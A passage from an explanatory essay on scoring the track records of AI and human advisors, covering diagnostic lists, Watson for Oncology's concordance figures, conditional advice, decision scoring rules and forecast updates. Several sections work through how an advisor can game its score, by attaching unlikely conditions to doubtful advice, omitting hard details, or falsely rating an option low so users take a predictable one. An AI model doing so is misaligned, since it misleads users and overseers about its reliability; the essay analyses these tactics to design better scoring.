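A more recent system shows a smaller gap. *Teaching large language models to reason like expert diagnosticians* (Buckley, Conci and colleagues, 2025) tested a system called CaBot on referral letters for 72 patients whose disease other doctors had failed to identify. CaBot mentioned the specific diagnosis or gene in 63.9% of cases and put the right diagnosis first in 48.6%. The paper's summary leads with 69% for cases in which CaBot "identified the working diagnosis", but the results section gives that figure as the share in which it named the correct broad category.

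Lists of tests are even easier to pad than lists of diagnoses. In Buckley and colleagues' benchmark, a testing plan gets full marks if it includes every test the doctors ordered, even if it adds others, so a model that recommended every available test would get full marks.

Even so, three possibilities may help a doctor more than one. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's first choice missed half of the brain tumours, while its top three missed 15%. If a biopsy can tell the three apart, the doctor gets most of the benefit of the list. A list can also include a condition that is unlikely but dangerous to miss. Even a diagnosis that is only close to correct can be useful. *Diagnostic Performance of Large Language Models for Orthopedic-Related Rare Diseases* counted only exact first choices as correct, but acknowledged that naming the right family of diseases might have led to a genetic test or a referral to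 a specialist centre.

The right scoring rule depends on what the user can do with the list. Counting any correct option is appropriate if the user will find the right one, 1/*k* credit if the user picks blindly, and counting only the first option if the user ignores the rest. Top-three accuracy is therefore a good measure for a doctor with a good test available, while first-choice accuracy is better for someone at home who has to take one of three medicines tonight. A record that covers both kinds of user needs both figures, with the length of the list fixed in advance.

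### Watson for Oncology in Bengaluru

The best-known dispute over how to credit an advisor that lists several options concerns Watson for Oncology, which IBM developed with the Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center. According to The Hospitalist, the system considered more than 100 patient attributes and labeled each treatment green ("recommended"), amber ("for consideration") or red ("not recommended").

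*Watson for Oncology and breast cancer treatment recommendations* (Somashekhar, Sepúlveda and colleagues, 2018) compared Watson's advice with the treatment choices of doctors at the Manipal Comprehensive Cancer Center in Bengaluru, India. A tumour board of 12 to 15 specialists there had chosen treatments for 638 breast cancers between 2014 and 2016. In 2016, the researchers ran the same cases through Watson and counted an agreement if it rated the board's choice green (recommended) or amber (for consideration). The board then did a blinded second review of the disagreements, because some treatments and guidelines had not existed when it first decided. The published summary reports agreement in 93% of cases.

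Coiera (2018), in *Journal Review*, found in the full paper that Watson's green recommendation matched the board's original choice in 46% of cases, and that also counting the amber options raised agreement to 73%. The second review raised it to 93%.

Coiera objected to the amber options because nobody could tell how many there were. Matching one of ten treatments is less impressive than matching one of two, because it may be luck. Coiera suggested reporting how far down Watson's list the board's choice appeared, which would have helped readers judge how much a match meant.

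The second review had a different flaw, since agreement could only rise or stay the same. A case that began as a disagreement could become an agreement, but one that began as an agreement never went back to the board, so it could not become a disagreement. If *a* is the original agreement, *c* the share of disagreements that turn into agreements, and *d* the share of agreements that would turn into disagreements, then

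agreement after a full review = *a* + (1 − *a*)*c* − *ad*

The study's design set *d* to zero. *IBM's Watson Achieves High Concordance in Tumor Board Test* (Hagen, 2016) reports from a conference that the board changed its decision in 63% of the disagreements. With *a* at 0.73, that gives 0.73 + 0.27 × 0.63 = 0.90. The researchers presented this 90% figure at the conference, and the final paper later reported 93%. If the board had also moved away from Watson in 10% of the original agreements, the result would have been 83%.

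Blinding doesn't solve this problem. If the doctors wavered between two reasonable treatments in many cases and might choose either one on a given day, a second look at only the disagreements would raise agreement even if medicine had not changed. In IBM's *Putting Watson to the Test for Cancer Care*, a company executive took the rise from 73% to 90% as a sign that Watson had kept up with the science. That may explain part of the rise, but the study can't show how much. The researchers could have found out by sending back all 638 cases, or the disagreements plus a random sample of the agreements.

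The lower figure, 73%, soon got less attention. *IBM Watson accurately matches oncologists' advice, study finds* (Monegain, 2016) described it as coming from "a separate, retrospective analysis". The ASCO Post's *SABCS 2016* left it out and reported 90% agreement overall, nearly 80% for cancers that had not spread and 45% for those that had. These rates can't all come from the same comparison, because an overall rate can't be higher than the rates for both of its parts. The two lower rates average 73% when weighted by the number of cases in each group (514 and 124), so they come from the first comparison.

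The board could also have been wrong, so agreeing with it doesn't show that the advice was right. In *Comparison of an oncology clinical decision-support system's recommendations with actual treatment decisions*, Suwanvecho, Suwanrusme and colleagues (2021) improved on the method by asking a panel of cancer doctors at a Bangkok hospital to judge treatments without knowing which came from Watson. In 70% of 313 pairs, Watson and the hospital's doctors chose the same treatment or the panel judged both treatments acceptable. Including pairs in which only one treatment was acceptable, Watson's was acceptable in 76% and the doctors' in 85%. But the panel never reviewed the 166 identical pairs, so if Watson and the doctors had chosen the same wrong treatment, it would have counted as acceptable.

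### "Consider" and other vague wording

Counting "for consideration" as a recommendation added 27 percentage points to Watson's agreement with the board. There was some justification for this because, as Suwanvecho and colleagues explain, Watson's green and amber labels both meant that a treatment was acceptable. A chatbot that writes "you could consider a replacement" or "a repair may be worth it" doesn't define these phrases. They may be polite recommendations, or they may introduce options that the chatbot mentions only for completeness.

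Graders often put hedged replies in a middle category, which postpones deciding whether they count as right or wrong. *Patient-Facing Radiology Communication with LLMs* sorted AI replies into accurate, ambiguous or incomplete, and wrong. On questions about diagnostic confidence, 31.5% of GPT-4o mini's replies were ambiguous or incomplete and 6.2% were wrong. Its error rate is therefore 6.2% if the middle group counts as right and 37.7% if it counts as wrong. Grok's replies were accurate 92.0% of the time, about 30 points more often than GPT-4o mini's. If the middle group counts as right, GPT-4o mini scores 93.8% and Grok can lead by at most 6.2 points.

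*DALPHIN* (2026), which compares AI systems with pathologists, calculates the pathologists' results with every inconclusive answer counted as right, with every one counted as wrong, and with estimated probabilities in between. The first two results are useful because they give a range that doesn't depend on how anyone reads a vague phrase. For GPT-4o mini, the range would be 62.3% to 93.8%, and its width would show readers how often the model hedges.

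A record-keeper can narrow the range by deciding in advance what common phrases mean. "I'd go with the repair" could count as a first choice, "consider a repair" as an item on the list, and "some people repair them" as no advice at all. Software could also ask the advisor separately which option it prefers. That answer should stay out of the main score, because the user never saw it and, as in the lottery experiment, it may not match the advice in the conversation.

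The graders should classify the wording before they know the outcome, or they may read "consider" as a recommendation whenever the option worked. At least two people should do this, and the report should state how much they agree beyond chance. The usual measure, *kappa*, has the same form as the correction for lists: (agreement − chance) ÷ (1 − chance). In the study by Brodeur and colleagues, two physicians agreed on the grade for 87% of o1-preview's testing plans, but kappa was only 0.26 because nearly all the plans got the top grade, and the physicians would have agreed about 82% of the time by chance.

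AI graders need the same check. Buckley and colleagues used GPT-4.1 to decide whether a list contained the right diagnosis, and it matched physicians' judgments 86% of the time. That is good enough to sort thousands of lists, but a gap of a few points between two advisors' scores could come from the grader.

### Advice that settles one part of the decision

An advisor may name a drug and leave the dose to the doctor. Suppose it recommends a drug for each of 100 patients and chooses the right one for 90. It gives a dose for 60 of them, and both drug and dose are right for 45. It is then right about the drug for 90% of patients, right about both drug and dose in 75% of the recommendations that include a dose, and gives a complete and correct prescription for 45% of all patients. An advisor judged only on what it states could improve its score by leaving out the dose whenever the right dose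 was hard to determine. The track record therefore needs to show how often the advisor states each component, which in this case is 100% for drugs and 60% for doses.

Scoring a recommendation as a whole is much harsher than averaging the scores of its parts. If a recommendation has five parts and each is right 90% of the time, independently of the others, all five are right only 59% of the time. Rao, Esmail and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Performance and Clinical Reasoning Tasks*, tested 21 models on questions that asked them to select every correct option. Their failure rate counted any answer that wasn't fully correct. It often exceeded 80% on differential diagnosis, although accuracy across all types of question was between 81% and 90%.

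Mass General Brigham, the hospital group behind the study, announced that every model failed to produce an "appropriate" differential diagnosis in over 80% of attempts. Peter Attia MD, a health website, puts accuracy on the same questions at around 75% with partial credit. The two results are compatible because the study counts an answer as a failure if any option is wrong. If a question has six options and a model judges each correctly 75% of the time, it gets all six right 18% of the time and fails the other 82%. A doctor would probably find a list with one omission more appropriate than the announcement suggests, but the strict rule does have the merit of penalising lists padded with wrong options.

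The choice of scoring rule can hide a difference between two advisors or reverse their ranking. *Use and accuracy of decision support systems using artificial intelligence* reports results for two versions of a system called Lung Cancer Assistant. One matched the recorded treatment exactly in 57% of cases and the other in 27%. With partial matches included, they scored 79% and 76%.

*Information-seeking failures of large language models in agentic clinical reasoning* (2026) reports two sets of results on cases of blood disease whose ranking depends on how partially correct diagnoses are scored. In the first set, 48.7% of diagnoses were correct and 34.3% partially correct. In the second, 44.6% were correct and 48.7% partially correct. The first set is better if only fully correct diagnoses count, but if partially correct ones earn half a point, the second is better, with 69.0% against 65.9%.

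Counting matching parts also ignores how much each part matters. For a 75-year-old with lung cancer, Watson recommended cisplatin with paclitaxel and radiation, while the Bangkok doctors gave carboplatin instead of cisplatin. The panel accepted both but preferred the doctors' choice because it was easier on the kidneys. In another case, the panel rejected Watson's combination partly because one drug, bevacizumab, could cause bleeding. A record of drug advice should have separate columns for the drug, the dose and the duration, and mark beforehand any component that could seriously harm the patient if it were wrong. If one of those components is wrong, the whole recommendation should be counted as wrong, even if everything else is right.

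## Advice that depends on a condition

In the dishwasher conversation, the assistant recommended a repair if the engineer quoted less than £150. The engineer quoted £160, a price for which the assistant had given no advice. The record-keeper can void the case, count the advice as right, or score the assistant's estimate of how likely a quote below £150 was.

Voiding advice whose condition was not met seems fair in a single case, but every void lowers coverage. Counting the advice as right follows elementary logic, in which "if X, then Y" is true whenever X is false. But an assistant could then earn a perfect record by making every recommendation depend on a condition that will never be met.

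The third treatment needs one more number from the advisor. Let *q* be its stated probability that the condition will hold, and *p* its stated probability that the advice will work if it does. If *x* is 1 when the condition holds and 0 when it doesn't, and *y* is the outcome as before, the score is

(*q* − *x*)² + *x*(*p* − *y*)²

If the assistant had put the chance of a quote below £150 at 80%, its penalty for the £160 quote would have been 0.8² = 0.64. With a quote of £140 and a repair that lasted, its penalty would have been 0.04 + 0.09 = 0.13. The rule rewards honest reporting of both probabilities, as long as the advisor can't influence whether the condition holds.

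### How forecasters, investors and doctors handle conditions

Forecasters usually void a conditional forecast if its condition isn't met. The forecasting site Metaculus, for example, asks some questions in pairs, such as whether a bill will pass if a certain party wins an election and whether it will pass if that party loses. After the election, the site annuls the question whose condition failed and scores the other. *Prediction markets*, in which people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens, can do the same by cancelling the trades and returning the money.

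It is worth pairing a question about what happens if a condition is met with one about what happens if it isn't, because a forecaster who answers both always has one answer that counts. Likewise, an assistant that says "repair it below £150, otherwise replace it" has given advice for any quote, so the case still counts if the quote is high.

In finance, a conditional instruction can cost money even if its condition is never met. A *limit order* to buy is an instruction to a broker to buy only at a stated price or lower. Suppose an adviser recommends buying a share at £9.80 when it trades at £10, and the price rises to £11 without falling to £9.80. The client never buys the share and misses a gain of £1 a share. Traders count such missed gains as part of *implementation shortfall*, the gap between a decision's result on paper and its result in practice. A fund manager can't leave the episode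 out of the fund's record, because the unspent cash stays in the portfolio and its return counts.

Investors can do this because a share has a price whether or not they buy it, but a repair has no result to record unless someone carries it out.

Medical plans often depend on a test. "If the swab shows strep, take penicillin; if not, take nothing" covers both results, so the outcome can count for the plan as a whole. But each half applies only to some patients, so if 20 of 100 swabs are positive, the record contains only 20 cases of the advice to take penicillin. The condition is the swab's result, which anyone can look up. "If you have strep" would be a worse condition for the record, because the swab can be wrong about who has it.

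Some conditions depend on what the user does later. Suppose an assistant says that a repaired dishwasher will last a year if the user cleans the filter every month. Of 100 repaired machines, 70 last the year. Assume for simplicity that cleaning makes no difference, and that half the users clean the filter, both among the machines that last and among those that fail. Scoring only the cases where the user cleaned it gives 35 successes out of 50, or 70%. But people tend to ask about the filter only after a breakdown. If the record-keeper checks only the 30 failures and voids the 15 where the user didn't clean the filter, the rate becomes 70 out of 85, or 82%. The record-keeper has to apply the same check to every case, preferably before the outcome is known.

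Sometimes nobody can tell whether a condition was met. The record-keeper should list these cases as unknown, like those of users who left before their outcome was known. For example, an advisor gives 100 pieces of conditional advice. The condition was met for 40 of them, was not met for another 40, which are void, and is unknown for 20. If 30 of the first 40 were right, the success rate for the known cases is 75%. If all 20 unknown conditions were met, the true rate could be anywhere from 50% (30 out of 60) to 83% (50 out of 60).

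### Attaching unlikely conditions to doubtful advice

An advisor can exploit void rules without saying anything false, because these rules leave a recommendation out of its record when the condition isn't met. Suppose an assistant gives 100 recommendations. It has good grounds for 60 of them, and 90% of those turn out right. The other 40 are little better than guesses, and half of those turn out right. Its success rate is 74%. If it attaches a condition that holds only one time in ten to each of the 40 doubtful recommendations, four of them are tested and two are right, so its success rate rises to about 88% (56 of 64).

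| Treatment of the 36 failed conditions | Success rate | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Void | 56 of 64 (88%) | 64% |
| Counted as right | 92 of 100 (92%) | 100% |
| Scored on the condition's stated probability | 56 of 64 (88%), plus a Brier score for the conditions | 64% for the advice |

The advice is no better than before, but its measured success rate has risen by 14 or 18 points. Counting advice as right when its condition fails is the worse of the two methods, because it also hides the fall in coverage.

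Scoring the conditions is of limited help, because an assistant could improve its overall average by adding many unlikely ones. Events that rarely happen are easy to forecast, so an assistant that honestly gives each condition a 10% chance gets an average Brier score of 0.09 on them, which looks excellent. The third treatment does make the assistant disclose that the conditions were unlikely, since its score on them would be 0.25 if it had implied that they were as likely as not. The scores for conditions therefore belong in a separate column, next to the average probability that the assistant gave them.

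Conditions also make the doubtful advice much harder to check. It takes 40 unconditional recommendations to estimate how good such advice is with a margin of error of about 15 percentage points. If the conditions hold only one time in ten, the same precision takes 400 recommendations.

Conditional advice can also succeed because of someone else's judgment. "Repair it if the engineer is confident that the repair will last" may have an excellent success rate because the engineer is skilled. To judge the assistant, a reader would need to know how often repairs last when an engineer is confident, with or without an assistant. Many conditions are still useful. With the £150 limit, the user knows what to find out and what to do with the answer, and can get the price by phone within a day. Banning conditions would push advisors to give unconditional recommendations even when a good advisor would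 say "it depends on the price".

### When the advice decides which outcome anyone sees

The engineer's quote didn't depend on what the assistant said, but often the condition is the user's own choice. "A repair has a 70% chance of lasting a year" applies only if the user pays for a repair, and the user decides whether to do so partly based on the 70% estimate. The advisor therefore influences which of its own forecasts anyone can test.

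Suppose there are two ways to fix a machine. Method A works with probability 0.6 and method B with probability 0.05. The advisor knows this, and the user always uses whichever method the advisor rates higher. The record-keeper scores the forecast for the chosen method with the Brier score and voids the other forecast.

An honest advisor reports 0.6 and 0.05, and the user takes A. The expected Brier score is

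0.6 × (0.6 − 1)² + 0.4 × (0.6 − 0)² = 0.24

Now suppose the advisor reports A at 0.04 and B, truthfully, at 0.05. The user takes B, and the expected score is

0.05 × (0.05 − 1)² + 0.95 × (0.05 − 0)² = 0.0475

Lower scores are better, so lying improves the advisor's score by about 80%, while the user's chance of a working machine falls from 60% to 5%. The false report about A never hurts the advisor's score, because nobody tries A. Over 100 such cases, the record would contain forecasts of 5% and about five successes, which looks like perfect calibration.

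The Brier score still rewards honesty on each forecast that gets tested. An honest forecast of *p* has an expected score of *p*(1 − *p*), where lower is better. This is largest at one half and shrinks towards zero as the outcome becomes more certain. An advisor that can steer the user therefore scores best when the user takes the most predictable option, even if that option is bad. An advisor that recommended an option sure to fail, and forecast the failure with certainty, would get a perfect score of zero.

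This can happen even if the AI isn't scheming. A developer who tests two versions of an assistant and keeps the one with the lower Brier score will keep the version that talks users out of A. In *Joint Scoring Rules*, Hudson (2024) lists this kind of selection as one way an AI could come to influence the outcomes it predicts, even if nobody directly trained it to.

### Why a better formula is not enough

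Economists and computer scientists have studied this problem as *decision markets*. In 1999, the economist Robin Hanson proposed that a decision-maker could open one prediction market for each possible action, take the action with the best forecast and void the other markets. *Decision Markets With Good Incentives*, by Chen, Kash and colleagues, shows how a trader could abuse this. Suppose a manager will hire developer A or B, and the market forecasts are a 60% chance that A would finish on time and an 80% chance that B would. An expert knows that A's true chance is 70% and that B's forecast is right. If the expert only raises A's forecast to 70%, the manager hires B, the market for A is void, and the expert earns nothing for the correction. If the expert also pushes B's forecast below 70%, the manager hires A, and the expert gets paid for correcting A's forecast.

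Othman and Sandholm proved in 2010 that if the decision-maker always picks an action by a fixed rule, no change to the scoring formula can make honest reports on every action the advisor's only best strategy. Suppose an advisor honestly rates B at 0.6, and the user takes B. The advisor gets the same score whether it rated A at 0.05 or 0.3, because the outcome doesn't depend on A.

A weaker goal is within reach for a single advisor. The score can make sure that the user takes the best action and hears the truth about that one, even if the forecasts for the other actions are worthless. Chen and Kash (2011), in *Information Elicitation for Decision Making*, give a score from Othman and Sandholm that does this. An advisor that reports *p* for the chosen action gets 2*p* − *p*² if it succeeds and −*p*² if it fails. In the notation used here, that is

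*y* − (*p* − *y*)²

or one point for a success, minus the Brier score. Higher is now better. Honest reports about A and B lead to A and an expected score of 0.36, while the lie leads to B and 0.0025. The point for success outweighs whatever the advisor could gain from an easier forecast.

Hudson explains that the extra point matters because scores such as Brier's treat success and failure alike, and no such score can achieve even the weaker goal with one advisor and a user who always takes the best-looking option. The scoring formula has to include which outcome the user wants.

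### Paying for a recommendation

Once the score includes success, the user hardly needs forecasts for all the options and can ask which one to take and how likely it is to work. Oesterheld and Conitzer study this arrangement in *Decision Scoring Rules*, where an expert recommends an action and predicts its outcome, the client follows the recommendation, and the expert's pay depends on the prediction and what happened. They ask which payment rules make the expert honest in both the recommendation and the prediction.

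The simplest rule is to give the expert a share of the result. *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2014) suggests that a company choosing between solar and wind energy could offer an expert a percentage of the profit. The expert then has the same goal as the company, and the company can always follow the recommendation.

For an AI advisor, the equivalent of a share of the profit is the plain success rate of the options it recommends. An advisor that steers users from A to B lowers this rate from 60% to 5%. A record with only a Brier score can reward such bad advice, but a reader who also sees the success rate will notice the problem.

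This approach has several drawbacks. Someone has to define success, and the definition can miss what the user cares about. If success means that a machine runs for a year, a machine that does so but floods the kitchen twice still counts. Hudson adds that the definition can fail if the outcome changes what the user wants or whether the user reports it honestly. The user also learns nothing reliable about the rejected options, which matters if A turns out to be unavailable and the user has to choose another.

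Success rates also depend on the cases. An advisor whose users all have an option with a 90% chance of success has an expected score of 0.81 under Othman and Sandholm's method, while an equally good advisor whose users can do no better than 60% has an expected score of 0.36. Correcting for this by subtracting the score of a baseline forecast for the same action brings back the original problem. Both scores contain the point for success, so it cancels and leaves only the difference between two Brier scores.

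In Chen and colleagues' energy example, a company is choosing between solar and wind. The current forecast gives solar a two-thirds chance of making a profit and wind two-fifths. An expert agrees about wind but believes that solar's chance is only one-third. If the expert corrects only the solar forecast, the company picks wind, so the correction is never tested and the expert gains nothing. If the expert also falsely claims that wind is hopeless, the company picks solar, and the expert expects to gain 2/9 of a point for correcting the solar forecast. The company then has a one-third chance of profit instead of two-fifths.

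### Choosing at random

A user who wants honest forecasts for every option must be willing to try every option. Chen and Kash proved that a strictly proper score for a single advisor exists whenever each action has some chance of being taken. Chen and colleagues then found a version that also works with several experts. The user draws the action at random, with any probabilities above zero, and divides the score by the probability of the action drawn. In their later paper, they compare this to a teaching assistant who has time to mark only one question per exam. The students have no reason to neglect any question if each one might be marked and the less likely ones count for more when they are marked.

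In the A/B example, suppose the user takes the higher-rated method 90% of the time and the other one 10% of the time.

| User's choice and scoring rule | Expected score if honest | Expected score if A is reported at 0.04 |
|---|---|---|
| Always the higher-rated method, plain Brier score | 0.24 | 0.0475 |
| Higher-rated method 90% of the time, plain Brier score | 0.221 | 0.098 |
| Higher-rated method 90% of the time, Brier score divided by the chance of the method taken | 0.288 | 0.601 |

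If the user only chooses at random, the advisor still benefits from lying, because the user tests the false forecast too rarely. Dividing each score by the chance that the user would take that method fixes this. If the advisor lies, the user takes A only 10% of the time, but A's score then counts ten times. The 10% chance and the tenfold weight cancel, so the advisor gains nothing by steering the user, and its expected score is the sum of the Brier scores it would get if the user could try both methods. For an honest advisor, that sum is 0.24 + 0.0475. The lie adds (0.04 − 0.6)² = 0.3136.

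The user's chance of success falls from 60% to 54.5%, because one time in ten the user deliberately takes the worse method, B. The record also becomes far noisier. When the user takes B and it works, even an honest advisor gets a score of 9.0. To estimate the advisor's average as precisely as with the plain Brier score, the record-keeper would need about 40 times as many cases. If the user took B only 1% of the time, the chance of success would fall by only about half a percentage point, but the record would need over 400 times as many cases.

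Chen and colleagues prove that this trade-off is unavoidable. As the smallest probability approaches zero, the most that the decision-maker might have to pay the experts grows without limit. *Implementing Securities Based Decision Markets with Stochastic Decision Rules* (Wang, 2020) describes insurance that moves this risk to a third party but doesn't remove it.

Decision makers also might not be willing to choose the worse option, even occasionally. Chen and colleagues concede that a manager's promise to hire the slower developer now and then isn't credible. Deliberately choosing the worse medical treatment would often be unethical. And a record-keeper for an AI advisor doesn't control the users, so the probabilities needed for the division would have to be estimates of what users would have done.

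The problem may be milder in practice than in theory, at least for simple systems. *Decision Market Based Learning For Multi-agent Contextual Bandit Problems* (Wang and Pfeiffer, 2022) simulated software agents that saw a ball drawn from one of two urns and reported how likely each urn was to be the desired type. When the decision-maker always took the higher-rated urn, most single agents still learned to report accurately, even though misreporting would have earned them more reward. Some learned to understate the chances of the urn they knew less about. With three agents reporting in turn, the first exaggerated and took most of the reward, but the others corrected its report, so the final forecasts were fairly accurate. When the decision-maker instead chose at random, taking the higher-rated urn 90% of the time and the other 10%, the agents quickly became accurate, but the decision-maker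 chose the desired urn less often than it could have.

These agents had only a few adjustable weights and learned in small steps, which made it hard for them to find some lies that would have benefited them. A more capable system might find such lies more easily.

### Advisors with a stake in the decision

An advisor may also care about the decision for reasons other than its score. *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (Boutilier, 2011) describes a mayor who will hold a ceremony in the park or, if rain is likely enough, in a banquet hall. The weather forecaster is related to the hall's owner and may get a kickback. An ordinary proper scoring rule doesn't stop the forecaster from exaggerating the chance of rain.

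Boutilier's solution is a *compensation rule*, which pays the expert for accuracy and subtracts whatever the expert gains from the decision. If the kickback is £100, the mayor deducts £100 from the forecaster's fee whenever the ceremony takes place in the hall. The forecaster's total income then depends only on the forecast's accuracy. The mayor may have to raise the fee by up to £100 so that the forecaster agrees to take part.

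The mayor needs to know roughly how big the kickback is. If the mayor knows only that it lies between £80 and £120, and that the forecaster gets nothing from a ceremony in the park, Boutilier's results show that the forecaster can gain at most £80 by lying. That maximum falls to £40 if the mayor estimates every such benefit at the same point in its range, for example the middle.

An assistant run by a shop that sells dishwashers has a similar interest in recommending replacements. But compensation can't fix the A/B case, because a user who takes B never finds out how A would have turned out. The rain forecast always gets tested, since the mayor's choice of where to hold the ceremony doesn't affect the weather. Also, if the shop's reward is a sale and the record is only a score, the record-keeper has to guess how many points a sale is worth.

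### Setting advisors against each other

Hudson's remedy is to use at least two advisors and score each against the others. With two, each advisor's score is its own accuracy on the chosen action minus the other's. Steering the user towards a predictable option raises both accuracies equally, so neither advisor's score improves.

Suppose two advisors both know the true probabilities for A and B, and the user believes the more favourable report on each method. If one advisor falsely reports A at 0.04 and the other reports the true 0.6, the user takes A, and the liar expects to lose by 0.3136. If both lie, the user takes B and they tie at zero. But either one could then expect to win by 0.3136 by reporting A honestly, which would lead the user to take it, so the shared lie isn't stable. Hudson proves that with two or more advisors who know the truth, in every stable outcome the user takes the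 best action and hears the truth about it. He also proves that, among scores that treat all outcomes alike, only those that add up to a constant can do this.

This remedy is easier to use than the others in one respect, because the user doesn't have to pick bad options at random or define success in the score. But the user has to consult two advisors in every case, and forecasts for the rejected options may still be wrong. Hudson shows that a user who also wants honest forecasts for some of the rejected options can get them by randomising among only the acceptable options.

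The assumption that the advisors know the same things matters a good deal, because an advisor with better information about one option has a reason to steer the user towards it. Suppose A's true chance is 0.6 and B's is 0.5, but the second advisor wrongly believes B's is 0.3. The user averages the two reports on each method. If the first advisor is honest, the user takes A and the advisors tie. If the first advisor claims that A has no chance, the averages are 0.3 for A and 0.4 for B, so the user takes B. The first advisor then wins by (0.3 − 0.5)² = 0.04, and the user gets a worse machine.

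Hudson tested the method on small neural networks that predicted eight possible outcomes for each of eight actions. Without competition, training first improved the forecasts, then made them much worse for the actions overall as the networks learned to influence the choice. The simulated user's results stopped improving. With competition, the forecasts and the user's results kept improving, even when the competing forecasts disagreed because they came from differently altered copies of one network. Hudson trained the networks directly on how their forecasts affected the user's choice, which may explain why manipulation was more common than in Wang and Pfeiffer's simulations.

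A competitive score is incomplete as a published track record because two equally skilled advisors would both average zero, whether they were excellent or poor. A user can use the score to choose between two assistants, but to know how often the better one is right, the user also needs its success rate and the number of cases behind it.

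## Advice that is later changed

When an advisor changes its advice before the outcome is known, the record-keeper has several versions to judge against one result. The record-keeper can score the first version, the last version, the version that stood at a moment fixed in advance, or every version weighted by how long it stood. Suppose an advisor gives an event a probability of 0.3 for 20 days and 0.9 for the next 10, after which the outcome is known.

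| Rule | Brier score if the event happens | Brier score if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| First version | 0.49 | 0.09 |
| Last version | 0.01 | 0.81 |
| Average over time | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Version standing on day 15 | 0.49 | 0.09 |
| Version standing on day 25 | 0.01 | 0.81 |

If the event happens, the time average is (20 × 0.49 + 10 × 0.01) ÷ 30 = 0.33. It is also 0.33 if the event doesn't happen, because the forecasts average 0.5 over the month. The change still affected the score, since an advisor that stayed at 0.3 throughout would have scored 0.49 if the event happened and 0.09 if it didn't. Averaging the forecasts before scoring them would be a mistake, because it would give 0.25 either way and hide part of the penalty for changing the forecast so sharply.

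If only the first version of a forecast counts, correcting a mistake does nothing for the advisor's record. Scoring only the last version lets an advisor be careless until the outcome is nearly obvious. Averaging the score over time rewards early corrections, which makes sense when people may look up the forecast on any day. Scoring the forecast at a fixed moment makes advisors easy to compare, but an advisor that knows the moment can neglect its forecast at other times.

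### Time averages on forecasting sites

Metaculus averages a forecaster's score over the time a question is open. In an example from its *Scores FAQ*, a question is open for five days. A forecaster enters 40% on day two, 70% on day three and 80% on day five, and the event happens. The site's basic score gives 0 points for a forecast of 50% and 100 for a correct forecast made with certainty. The daily scores are 0 on day one, before the first forecast, then −32, +49, +49 and +68, for an average of +27. The 70% counts twice because the forecaster did not change it on day four.

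Metaculus chose this method because it encourages people to keep their forecasts up to date. The site considers one-off scoring suitable for events where everyone predicts at the same time. It also has "spot" scores, which count only the forecast in place at a set time, usually when the site reveals the crowd's forecast.

Good Judgment Open, another public forecasting site, averaged each forecaster's daily Brier scores in a way that encouraged dishonesty. Sempere and Lawsen (2021), in *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms*, proved this with a question that can end early. Suppose an event has a 10% chance of happening after two weeks, and otherwise the question runs for a year and the answer is no. A forecaster reports *p* for the first two weeks and, if nothing has happened, 0 after that. If the event happens, the first two weeks are the forecaster's whole record on the question.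 If it doesn't, they are only 2 weeks out of 52. The expected score is

0.1(1 − *p*)² + 0.9 × (2/52) × *p*²

This is lowest when *p* is about 0.74, so a forecaster who believes 10% does best to report 74%. The shorter the early period, the stronger the temptation. With a 1% chance that the event happens on the first day of a two-year question, the best report is about 88%. (The paper prints 99.86% for this case, but its own formula gives 88%.)

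Sempere and Lawsen found the expected pattern in a real question about whether Thailand's prime minister would leave office by April 2021. The crowd's early forecasts look too high, although the researchers doubt anyone inflated them on purpose. One question is weak evidence of how much the rule distorted forecasts in practice, but the proof doesn't depend on it.

The remedy is to set the weight of each day before the question opens. Metaculus divides by the question's scheduled length and, if the question ends early, enters zeros for the remaining days. In the example above, the first two weeks then count for 2/52 whatever happens, and the best report is the forecaster's true estimate, 10%. The drawback is that a forecaster who was right about an early event gets a small score. This confuses people often enough that Metaculus addresses it in its FAQ.

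Many forecasts about household repairs have the same structure. A repaired dishwasher can fail in its second week, but the repair counts as a success only if the machine lasts the full year. If an assistant updated its estimate every week, the record-keeper would have to divide by 52 weeks even for machines that broke down in the second week.

### Hurricane forecasts at fixed lead times

Weather forecasters change their advice constantly, and they keep every version. The US National Hurricane Center updates its forecast for each storm every six hours, predicting the storm's position and strength at eight points in time, from 12 to 120 hours ahead. *Forecast Verification Report* (Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues, 2026) describes how the center scores these predictions separately by *lead time*, the time between the forecast and the moment it predicts. The center uses a storm's position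 at noon on Friday to score both the five-day forecast from Sunday noon and the 12-hour forecast from Thursday midnight, so the later forecast does not replace the earlier one.

Separate scores are necessary because late forecasts are much easier. In the 2025 Atlantic season, the center's average error in position was 20 nautical miles at 12 hours and 162 at 120 hours. If all forecasts went into one average, a forecaster who waited until 12 hours ahead would look about eight times as accurate as one who forecast five days ahead. *Improving the Measurement of the Quality of Forecasts in Prediction Tournaments* argues that of two equally accurate forecasts, the earlier one is better. Predicting an industry's annual sales to within 1% is more impressive a year before the figure is published than five days before.

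The center has other rules that would suit a record of AI advice. It compares models only on the same set of forecasts. Google DeepMind's hurricane model was not available for the first two Atlantic storms of 2025, so the comparison that includes it leaves out those storms entirely. The center also accounts for when a forecast became available. One major weather model finishes its noon run about an hour after the official forecast goes out, so the center compares the official forecast with an adjusted version of the model's previous run. If a storm changes suddenly and the center issues a special advisory between two regular ones, the original forecast still counts.

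Fixed lead times also show where one forecaster beats another. In 2025, DeepMind's model was slightly more accurate than the official track forecasts from 12 to 72 hours ahead in the Atlantic, and more accurate from 48 to 120 hours ahead in the eastern Pacific. Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026) reports results for the Atlantic and the eastern and central Pacific in the 2026 season up to 6 September. DeepMind's track forecasts beat the official ones by as much as 30% at five days, while its forecasts of storm strength were about as accurate as the official ones.

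### The version the user acted on

When hospitals judge reports on X-rays and scans, they have to choose which version to judge. At many teaching hospitals, a trainee writes a preliminary report overnight and a senior radiologist issues the final one in the morning. The final report is usually more accurate, but an emergency doctor may have already sent the patient home because of the preliminary one.

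Suppose senior radiologists make important changes to 20 of 1,000 overnight reports. A record of the final reports would leave out those 20 errors, even though the doctors on duty that night had only the preliminary versions. Comparing the two versions gives a disagreement rate of 2%. This rate is close to the error rate only if the senior radiologists are nearly always right, because it counts the later opinion as the truth, as in the second review of Watson's cases.

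Advice is best scored as it stood when the user committed to an action, such as paying the engineer, because that is the version that could have helped or harmed them. Weighting each version's score by how long it stood makes little sense in a chat. The dishwasher assistant's first answer stood for perhaps a minute and its second for the following year, so the weighted average would be almost the same as the second answer's score.

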